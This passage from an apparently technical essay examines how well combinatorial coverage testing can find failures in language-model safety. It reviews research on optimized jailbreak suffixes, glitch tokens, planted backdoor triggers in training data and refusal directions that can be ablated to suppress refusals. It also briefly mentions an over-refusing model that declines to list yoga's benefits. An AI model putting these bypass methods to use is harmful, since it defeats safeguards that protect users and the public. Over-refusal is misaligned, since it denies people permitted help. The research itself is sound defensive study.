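To calculate how often the defence succeeds, they call a working suffix *k-unstable* if changing *k* or more of its characters makes the attack fail, but changing fewer does not.

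### At least 91 of 100 characters

This definition puts a lower limit on the order. Suppose a suffix has *m* characters, and some *s* of them form a failure-triggering combination, so that they produce the failure whatever the other characters are. Someone could then change all the other *m* − *s* characters and the attack would still work. But *k* changes always break it, so *m* − *s* can be at most *k* − 1, which gives

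s ≥ m − k + 1.

If changing any ten characters of a 100-character suffix breaks it, but changing nine never does, then a triggering combination needs at least 91 of the original characters, and any 91 are enough. There are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose 91 characters from 100, and each is a separate triggering combination.

The interaction order is also high when counted in tokens. If the suffix has twenty tokens of five characters each, replacing two tokens can change ten characters. At most one token is therefore free to vary, so a combination that triggers the failure must include at least nineteen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a covering array of strength nineteen would have at least 10⁸⁹ rows.

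In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) used a different method on older open models. On average, they could remove only about 4% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes and 7.5% from 30-token suffixes without significantly reducing the attack's success. Whether a token can be removed is an easier test to pass than the one in the definition of a triggering combination, because replacing a removable token with some other tokens may still break the attack.

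### How far to trust the bound

Robey and colleagues call *k*-instability a simplifying assumption, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say it "rarely holds in practice". They changed increasing numbers of characters in attacks on the same two models and found that the success rate fell gradually. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, their fitted curve starts at about 30% with no changes, reaches 5% between five and six changes and 2% at ten, then levels off at 1.3%. They therefore propose a looser definition, in which changing *k* or more characters stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε.

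The last 1.3% may have little to do with the suffix. If the success rate no longer depends on how many characters have changed, the model may answer a few of the requests anyway, or the scoring may count some refusals as answers.

We can derive a weaker bound without assuming that ten changes always break the suffix. Suppose that it still works less than 1% of the time after ten random changes. If a triggering combination has *s* characters, the changes miss all of them with probability

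C(100 − s, 10) / C(100, 10),

and whenever they do, the attack still works. This probability is below 1% only if *s* is at least 36. On Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve, about 6.5% of the successes survive ten changes. If all the suffixes had 100 characters and behaved alike, the minimum would be 23.

The order could also be higher than 91. A triggering combination must work whatever the other characters are, so if one replacement at some position breaks the attack, every such combination must include that position. If all 100 positions have such a replacement, the order is 100. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that even a few changes can stop an attack, so such positions are probably common. The evidence therefore supports an order of at least a few dozen characters for these suffixes, but not a precise figure.

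The number of tokens an optimized failure depends on also varies with how the attacker searched. Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that PAIR, an automated method they class as semantic, produces prompts that are harder to break than these suffixes, so the bound gives a lower minimum order for PAIR's prompts.

### The other suffixes that work

The bound applies only to combinations in the one suffix the researchers tested. Taken literally, *k*-instability requires every string with *k* or more changes to fail, so no very different suffix could work on the same request. Random changes cannot test this, because they would almost never turn one working suffix into another.

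There may be many other working suffixes. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama 3 8B's vocabulary of over 10⁵ tokens gives an attacker more than 10¹⁰⁰ twenty-token suffixes to choose from. If only one in 10³⁰ worked, there would still be 10⁷⁰ working suffixes, and random testing would not find any of them. By the rarity limit derived earlier, failures that rare must depend on combinations of at least six tokens. One suffix could therefore depend on nineteen tokens and another on six.

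If testers list a known suffix as a single factor and it works on many requests, the order of the failure drops from nineteen, counted in tokens, to one. If the suffix works on only one kind of request, the failure is an interaction between the suffix and the request.

### Context in image networks

Research on image networks also connects adversarial inputs with high-order interactions, but it uses "order" in the other sense mentioned earlier. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, define the interaction between two pixels *i* and *j*, when a set *S* of other pixels is also visible, as

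v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S).

Here *v* is the log probability the network assigns to the correct class when given only those pixels. They average this quantity over sets *S* of *m* pixels and call *m* the order. Every interaction is between two pixels, and its order is the number of pixels in the context *S*. They used grid cells instead of single pixels to save computing time.

They then made small changes across each picture, designed to make the network misclassify it. In ResNet-18, a standard network, interactions changed little when less than half of the picture was visible as context. With 95% visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059. They conclude that such attacks mainly affect high-order interactions.

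Order in this sense does give some information about how many cells act together. The interaction between two cells in a context is the sum of the AND interactions (defined earlier) that include both cells and otherwise only cells from that context. An interaction of two cells therefore contributes equally at every order. An interaction of ten cells contributes only when the context includes the other eight, which happens about 66% of the time when 95% of the picture is visible but only 0.4% of the time when half is. A change that appears when nearly the whole picture is visible, and hardly at all when half is, suggests interactions among many cells.

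Ren and colleagues explain their result by noting that the attack altered the whole picture, so a larger context also contained more of the alterations. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker must alter many cells. In networks trained to resist these attacks, more of the effect came from low and middle orders.

They also found that adversarial pictures were fragile, much like suffixes. On ResNet-18, erasing a random 10% of the pixels restored the correct class for 20% of the adversarial pictures, and erasing 30% restored it for 44%. But they stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so many of these pictures were probably only just misclassified.

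### Failures from a single token

Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so the model may see some tokens rarely or never in training. These *glitch tokens* can produce garbled or unrelated output. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for them by examining the numbers that a model stores for each token, which remain distinctive if training has hardly changed them. They then prompted the model to repeat each suspicious token, and counted the token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

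When one such token is enough to cause a failure, the order in tokens is one, and testers can check the whole vocabulary with one short test per token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this for ten open models in *GlitchPatch*, asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks on 14.88% of the vocabulary. This definition of a glitch is broad, but even on repetition alone, every model failed on between 7 and 10% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's much lower figures come from a stricter test and mostly older models.

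The order is higher when counted in characters. For example, Tang and colleagues gave a model the string "fortawesome", which is a single token. The model took it to be a fort-building game, but when they added a space ("fort awesome"), it described the icon library they had meant. The failure depends on one token but presumably on all eleven letters. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the glitch tokens by dividing the same strings into different tokens, so the failure depends on how the text is split into tokens, not just on the text itself.

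A single token can also affect refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. After the repair, which left the text unchanged, 6.1% were unsafe.

Testers can now list "contains a token that the model rarely saw in training" as a factor before seeing a failure, although no tester would list a specific token such as "fortawesome". People thought of this category only after finding examples. In the OLMo model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 191 such tokens by testing nearly the whole vocabulary. Testing only the 2% that looked least trained found 175 of them.

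### Phrases planted in the training data

An attacker can also create a failure by adding documents to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally. The attack did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

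In another experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when trigger words were present. Without the trigger, the model still refused most harmful requests, even when they contained a similar phrase. Ordinary evaluations can easily miss a failure this specific. The failure's interaction order, counted in tokens, is still no higher than the number of tokens in the trigger. The attacker knows the trigger before anyone sees the model fail, so the trigger is a named factor for the attacker but not for the testers.

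In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured what each word of a trigger contributes. They trained a small Llama model to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The table shows the percentage of test texts to which the model gave the attacker's label. The figure for texts with neither word is approximate, because it comes from tests with a phrase they had not planted as a trigger.

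| | Without "Bond" | With "Bond" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "James" | 20 | 41 |
| With "James" | 43 | 87 |

If the separate effects simply added up, the full phrase would reach 43 + 41 − 20 = 64%. It reaches 87%, so there is a two-way interaction. But the interaction is only 11.5 percentage points, compared with main effects of 34.5 for "James" and 32.5 for "Bond", and the two main effects together account for 94% of the variance. The number of words needed to trigger a failure depends on what failure rate counts as failing. At 40%, either word is enough, while at 50% it takes both. The analysis also leaves out word order, although reversing the phrase to "Bond James" made the trigger much less effective.

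Planting additional phrases can reduce the number of words an attacker needs. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues also planted phrases that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar", the success rate of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71%.

A large test could find short triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a text of 1,000 tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about 2.5 million texts could include every pair. Testing those texts would find a two-token trigger if it worked at any position in a text, even surrounded by nonsense. Covering every three-token sequence would take about 125 billion texts.

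Random character changes are less effective against short triggers because they often leave the trigger intact. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, a ten-character phrase like "James Bond" remains whole in about 35% of the copies. At 5%, it remains whole in about 60%, which would usually be enough for the attack to win the majority vote if the intact phrase always worked.

A factor that testers can easily name may also have a high order in tokens. For example, whether a request is in Swahili depends on many tokens, because a request with a few Swahili words could otherwise be in English. The table shows that a factor's order in tokens doesn't indicate whether testers can name it beforehand.

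| Failure | Could testers have listed it? | Order in tokens | Order once listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play in Swahili | yes | high | 2 |
| Optimized suffix that works on many requests | no | probably most of its tokens | 1 |
| Glitch token | only as a category | 1 | 1 |
| Planted two-word phrase | no, but the attacker could | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The last column describes the testers' list, and a description by the model's internal activations could give different numbers again.

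### How fragile models are now

Most of the evidence on how fragile suffixes are comes from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are several generations old. We can't infer from it how often a search would succeed against a current commercial assistant, or how many tokens the resulting suffix would need.

There is better evidence that unusual tokens are still a problem. Tang and colleagues tested ten models, including recent open ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and each model failed at least one of the three tasks on more than a tenth of its vocabulary. For GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, they cite a bug report on a developer forum and posts on LessWrong, which suggest that the problem persists but don't measure how common it is.

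According to Du and colleagues, open models can be made much harder to attack with suffixes. They fine-tune a model so that a search either stalls on harmless suffixes or finds ones with recognisable tokens, which the developer can trace. They report an average attack success rate below 0.01%, and say that the defence also holds when the attacker knows which tokens serve as traps. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes, however, so there could be working ones that their searches did not reach.

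## The same failures described by internal activations

An optimized suffix may need nearly all of its tokens to work, yet have a simple effect inside the model. In several open models, many different suffixes lower the same internal number, and the model becomes less likely to refuse as that number falls. If the number determines whether the model refuses, a failure of order nineteen in tokens has order one in *activation coordinates*, which describe the model's state by directions or features in its internal activations.

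### A direction for refusal

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token in its input, and updates the lists in a series of layers. Each list is thousands of numbers long, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

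r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions.

They did this at every layer and at each of the *template tokens*, the fixed tokens after the instruction that mark where the request ends and the answer begins. They then tested all these candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

An activation's *refusal score* is its component along r. When Arditi and colleagues removed this component throughout 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to a newer model, Qwen3-8B.

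Arditi and colleagues also examined an optimized suffix that worked on a small Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with a random suffix and with the optimized one. The activation at the last template token stayed closely aligned with r when the suffix was random, but the alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions when the suffix was optimized. They acknowledge that this part of their study covers only one model and one suffix.

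### The route from the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best on 20 to 60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its *universality*.

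A token can influence later tokens only through *attention*, the part of each layer that copies information from one position to another. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens just before the answer stopped nearly every attack, while blocking it to other groups did so only occasionally. They then took 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one failed and one successful, and replaced the information attention copied to the template tokens in the failed attack with the information it copied there in the successful one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Attention from the suffix to the template tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all of these attacks and sufficient for most.

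They also measured the suffix's *dominance*, meaning its share of everything that attention delivers to the last template token. Optimized suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other endings, including handwritten ones that told the model to cooperate. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained. The trend held among attacks that ended in a refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of attacks succeeding.

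The best evidence that suffixes depend on this route comes from weakening it. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of attention links between the user's text and the template tokens to a tenth of their strength, without specifying which part of the text was the suffix. On 1,500 attack prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. However, the suffixes came from searches on the unprotected models, and a search on a protected model might find suffixes that work in some other way.

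### Predicting which suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) asked why a suffix made for one request works on another. For each of four open models, they optimized 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

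They tried to predict success from three quantities: the request's refusal score without a suffix, the *suffix push* (how far the suffix lowers that score) and the *orthogonal shift* (how far it moves the activation in all other directions). The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. The last row gives the share of variance that the quantities and their pairwise interactions explain.

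| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score without the suffix | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push was the best predictor for every model except Vicuna. An increase of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen 2.5 and about 3 for Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, which were positive for some models and negative for others. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variance. When Ball and colleagues moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, suffix push again predicted success. When they moved suffixes from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2, too few attacks worked to show any pattern.

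They also report that the interactions among the three quantities were small compared with the main effects, so the effect order in these coordinates is close to one. But this holds for log-odds, and the size of an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and each of two changes multiplies its odds by ten. Either change alone raises the success rate to about 9%. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of about 17% when both changes are made, but the actual rate would be about 50%. The changes therefore interact strongly in the success rates that testers usually record, even though they don't interact in log-odds.

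The evidence that a larger push causes success, rather than just accompanying it, is modest. When Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, the average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at two others.

### One number and many combinations

A failure can involve many tokens and still depend on a single number. Suppose a model answers a harmful request once a twenty-token suffix has lowered its refusal score by at least 19 points. At each position, 50 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary lower the score by one point, and the rest do nothing. The failure then requires nineteen effective tokens, so every failure-triggering combination has size nineteen. There are 20 × 50¹⁹ of these combinations, or about 4 × 10³³, but they all meet the same condition of lowering the refusal score by at least 19 points. Randomly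 replacing two tokens in a working suffix would almost always break it, which would show that the suffix was fragile but not that it shared this condition with the other working suffixes.

Real models don't simply add up their tokens in this way. But if many different suffixes act through one internal quantity, as the experiments suggest, the failures share a structure that token counts don't show.

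As the rarity limit requires, the single condition in the example is extremely rare: only about two in 10⁵⁶ suffixes meet it.

However, an order of one in activation coordinates can be trivial. The final activation determines the probability of every next token, so some quantity close enough to the output will always separate refusals from answers. One such quantity is the probability that the answer begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Such a factor is little more than a label for inputs that make the assistant fail. The refusal direction is more informative because researchers calculate it from requests without suffixes, yet it helps predict which suffixes will work.

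### Refusals with a backup

Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

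Removing these directions had more varied effects. In Gemma 2, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal ended at most 14% of the refusals in a common test set, but removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together ended 81%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 were 39% and 70%. The kinds of refusal therefore share a large component, but the direction for one kind can miss much of it.

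*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model's activations may still mark a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

If either of two directions is enough to produce a refusal, an attack has to suppress both, so the failure has order two. With more independent directions, the order would be higher.

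Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found a backup of this kind in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a list of thousands. For 861 harmful requests, they looked for small sets of features whose removal made the model answer. They found 110 such features in Llama 3.1 8B, 77 of which were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 2,538, of which 1,656 were inactive in the same way.

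When Prakash and colleagues removed both the active and inactive features, Llama answered about 600 harmful requests and Gemma about 280. When they removed only the active features, those numbers fell to 372 and 103. They explain that removing the active features switches on the inactive ones, which then keep the refusal going. For a request with such a backup, removing either group alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model answer. The separate effects are zero, so the joint effect comes entirely from an interaction.

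They also compared two statistical methods for choosing which features to remove from Llama. Llama answered 57% of the requests after they removed the features chosen by a method that allowed for pairwise interactions, against 12% for a method that scored each feature separately. The comparison may exaggerate the importance of interactions, because the first method searched for features similar to ones that Prakash and colleagues already knew to matter.

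The backup features may be consistent with the earlier single-direction result. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, which would also disable any backup feature that acts along it. The same refusal could then have order one when measured in directions and a higher order when measured in features.

### Coordinates that testers choose but cannot set

Researchers choose activation coordinates just as testers choose factors. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Two teams that trained their own autoencoders could therefore find interactions among different numbers of features in the same model. The features are also hard to name. When three annotators assigned categories of harm to a sample of features, only 13% of their majority labels matched the categories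 on which the features were active.

We face a similar choice with directions, because we can rotate the axes of activation space without losing information. Depending on the axes, r can be a single coordinate or a combination of thousands. Arditi and colleagues also say that the meaning of r is unclear, and it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The best reason to use r is that changing it has a specific effect. Removing it made little difference to most measures of general ability, though accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. This specific effect makes r a reasonable causal variable by the criteria discussed earlier.

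The refusal score is a poor factor for a test suite because testers who write requests cannot set it directly. Developers can change it inside the model, but this may create a state that no text produces. A covering array of internal states could therefore contain failures that no user could cause, much like a test plan with impossible disk settings. To find out whether any text produces a particular state, developers would have to search for such text, as an attacker does.

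Rewording a request can change its refusal score, but this seems to have little effect on whether attacks succeed. Ball and colleagues generated ten rewordings of each request and compared the changes in refusal score with the changes in attack success. The correlation was −0.08 for Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Testers can still record the score of every request. If the model refuses a request that has an unusually low score, they might try more versions of it.

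### Patterns that people do not perceive

The structure behind these failures might also lie in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued this for image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the feature is *useful* when

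average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is *robust* if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both kinds, because both help it predict the label.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to training images so that a classifier put them in the wrong class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class, although people don't notice them. This could also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data would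 learn the same patterns.

Other researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which are irregular blind spots specific to one trained network.

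Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a related claim about text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for strings that look like noise to people but let language models recover an original sentence, and tested them on five models not used in the search. The models correctly answered 80% of questions about invented facts when given these strings, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for its shuffled words mixed with special characters. On simple maths problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%.

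Models can also learn from such strings. Duan and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as noise. A judge preferred these models' answers 49.7% of the time over those of models trained on readable instructions. On a second benchmark, the models trained on noise scored 2 to 12 points higher than models trained with blank instructions.

Much of the meaning seems to come from ordinary words that remain in the noisy strings. The tokens that also appeared in the original sentence had the most influence, and the strings worked much less well when Duan and colleagues excluded those tokens from the search. The study is therefore good evidence that models can recover meaning from noisy text, but weaker evidence that they share a hidden vocabulary. Its strings also preserve the meaning of a sentence, whereas an optimized suffix only has to change what the model does. The experiments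 therefore don't show that a suffix that looks like nonsense carries meaning for the model, though it might.

Failures outside the testers' named factors can therefore still have a common structure. Many optimized suffixes work through the same mechanism and lower the same refusal score. A tester could name "low refusal score" in advance, though not the strings that produce it. But the known structure explains attack success much better in some models than in others. For Llama 3.2, the quantities that Ball and colleagues measured explained 19% of the variance in attack success, while unexplained differences between individual requests and suffixes accounted for another 47%. Some of those differences may have causes that nobody has measured yet, and others may be unrelated weaknesses specific to that network.

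## What a passed coverage test supports in a safety argument

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though neither tokens nor activations give testers a complete list of what can make it fail. They may support the decision with a *safety argument*, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the company in the running example cites a covering array that its assistant passed, how much this adds to the argument depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the array, and on whether anyone will deliberately look for failures.

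### Three premises

Passing every test in an array of strength *t* rules out failures within the factor model if three premises hold:

1. Low order: every failure comes from a combination of at most *t* listed levels.
2. Uniformity: all texts in the same cell give the same result.
3. Repeatability: the same text gives the same result every time.

As shown earlier, low order means that, for any given failure, some test in the array contains the levels that trigger it. Uniformity and repeatability then ensure that this test fails, whichever text the testers use and whenever they run it.

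For conventional software, the interaction rule is evidence that failures depend on combinations of only a few factors. This premise fails for an optimized suffix, because no combination of the levels listed for the test triggers the failure. Listing every token position as a factor wouldn't help, since the failure might then depend on specific tokens at nineteen positions.

Ordinary variation between realizations breaks uniformity. If one in five wordings of a Swahili role-play request makes the assistant fail, testers who try only one wording may pick one that passes. Trying twenty random wordings would reveal the failure 99% of the time. An adversarial suffix also breaks uniformity, but testers would not find one by trying any practical number of random endings.

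Most deployed assistants pick each token at random from the more likely ones instead of always choosing the most probable, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on the next.

### Answers that differ between runs

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) states this last difficulty precisely as the *jailbreak oracle problem*. Given a model, a request and a rule for drawing tokens, does any harmful answer have a probability above a chosen threshold? Checking every answer is impossible, because with ten candidate tokens at each step there are 10²⁰ possible answers of only twenty tokens.

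The program BOA first draws ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores less likely answers, starting with those that a second model rates as most promising. BOA was tested against plain sampling on 128 harmful requests, and both methods processed the same number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling found a harmful answer to 11.7% of the requests and BOA to 24.2%.

A search that finds no harmful answer proves little unless it has covered every answer above the threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers to 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and completed the search without finding any on only eight.

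The threshold also doesn't tell us how often users would receive a harmful answer, whatever its wording. Lin and colleagues say that their default setting corresponds to harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 runs, but the setting compares the probability of one exact answer with that of a typical exact answer of the same length. Each exact wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, and many different wordings can be harmful.

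The rule for drawing tokens also matters, because a coverage result obtained under one rule may not hold under another. By default, Llama 3.1 8B drew from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. When Lin and colleagues had it draw from a fixed number of tokens instead, BOA found harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests. A fixed number can include unlikely tokens even when the model is almost certain to refuse. Testers should therefore either list the rule as a factor or report which one they used.

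We can replace uniformity and repeatability with a weaker premise about probabilities. Suppose some combination of at most *t* levels makes at least a share *q* of runs fail, whatever the other levels are. Each run uses a freshly drawn text and a freshly sampled answer. The array contains the combination in at least one test, so if the testers repeat every test *m* times, the chance that they see no failure is at most

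(1 − q)ᵐ.

With *q* = 1% and *m* = 300, this is 4.9%. The five-test pairwise array for the company's four factors would then take 1,500 runs, and would have at least a 95% chance of revealing any pair of levels that causes failures in 1% of runs.

This calculation assumes that graders recognise every harmful answer. If they miss a fifth of them, the chance of a false pass rises from 5% to 9%. The calculation also applies only to texts like the ones the testers sample. If testers write formal Swahili and users write slang, the 300 runs provide little evidence about the answers users will get.

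### Users who search and users who don't

Suppose one input in a billion makes the assistant fail, and the testers try a million inputs at random. The probability that they miss every failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%.

For users who are not looking for failures, a rate this low may be acceptable. A service with 100 million requests a day would fail about once every ten days. However, the million passed tests don't establish a rate this low. The testers can be 95% confident only that it is below about three in a million, which would allow up to 300 failures a day.

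An adversary's chances depend on whether it can tell when part of an attack is right. If a lock has nine dials of ten digits each, one combination in a billion opens it, and a burglar who tries a million combinations at random has a 0.1% chance of success. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the burglar needs at most 90 tries.

A search guided by a model's outputs gets feedback, because the output probabilities show whether it is getting closer to a failure. This feedback is imperfect, and the search can get stuck. Still, its success depends mainly on how much information the outputs contain about where failures are, and testers can infer little about that from knowing that failures are rare.

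Advocates of coverage can reply that covering arrays are meant to test accidental combinations and that adversarial search is a separate test. Cody and colleagues take a similar position. They answer their critics only for natural inputs, and concede that their point about adversarial inputs "may be true" for measures of coverage inside a neural network.

This reply is fair when the people who can send text to the system have no reason to attack it, as with a tool that summarises a company's own reports for its staff. If some pair of ordinary conditions makes the tool fail, an array will find it with few tests. The company would learn little about its users' experience from a search for strange strings.

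The separation is harder to maintain for an assistant that reads web pages or emails. An attacker can put a suffix in a page, and a user who asks for a summary of the page will then submit the suffix without knowing. People can also copy a working suffix that someone has published, without doing any search. Even a user who rewords a refused request thirty times is running a crude search, with the refusals as feedback. In these cases, the inputs no longer resemble a random sample of accidental combinations.

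A public chat assistant will have both kinds of user, so its developers need both tests. High coverage on one doesn't make up for a weak search on the other.

### Coverage inside the network

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage without a list of named factors, by looking at the network's neurons. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017 with the tool DeepXplore, is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold during testing. The idea came from code coverage in conventional software.

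*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined this with *t*-way coverage in a system called DeepCT. DeepCT treated each neuron as a factor with two levels, depending on whether its output was positive, so two neurons in the same layer had four possible combinations. For each combination that no test had yet produced, DeepCT calculated the smallest change to an image that would produce it.

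The DeepCT paper tested its method on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It first ran both networks on 10,000 random variations of each of 1,000 images and excluded the 266 images on which at least one network made an error. DeepCT was then run on 50 of the remaining images and found errors on all 50 in both networks, even when it worked only on the first layer of neurons. This took an average of 4,073 tests per image for one network and 8,547 for the other. The random tests had produced all four combinations for only about 2% of the neuron pairs in one network and 1% in the other.

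The result supports coverage less strongly than it appears to, because DeepCT, unlike the random tests, also used the network's weights to calculate precise changes to each image, much as an attacker might. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the paper that Cody and colleagues were answering, argues that this kind of search is more likely than high coverage to explain the errors. Ma and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because they didn't compare DeepCT with a targeted search that ignored coverage. They also doubted that their method of calculating the changes would scale to large networks.

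Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term that rewards neuron coverage to two existing attack methods and varied its weight, producing 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success in causing errors, only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call the measure useless.

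Other measures of internal coverage have similar problems. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many were insensitive to how varied a test suite was and how well it detected defects. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains why a better formula might not help. High coverage means that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training. If the training data left something out, tests with the same gap could still score highly.

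A coverage measure can fall when testers add tests. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a leading measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still includes the first two tests. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

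Coverage of named factors has neither defect, since adding a test can never lower it and it can't exceed 100%. Neuron coverage doesn't depend on the testers' list, but the evidence so far suggests that this doesn't make it a good guide to failures.

Internal coverage may be more useful for spotting attacks as they happen. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that attacks and ordinary requests activated different neurons. A detector based on this difference classified an average of 93.61% of requests correctly. That accuracy would not be enough on its own for a busy service. If the detector wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary requests, and one request in 10,000 was an attack, it would raise about 600 false alarms for every attack.

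### A lock that doesn't click

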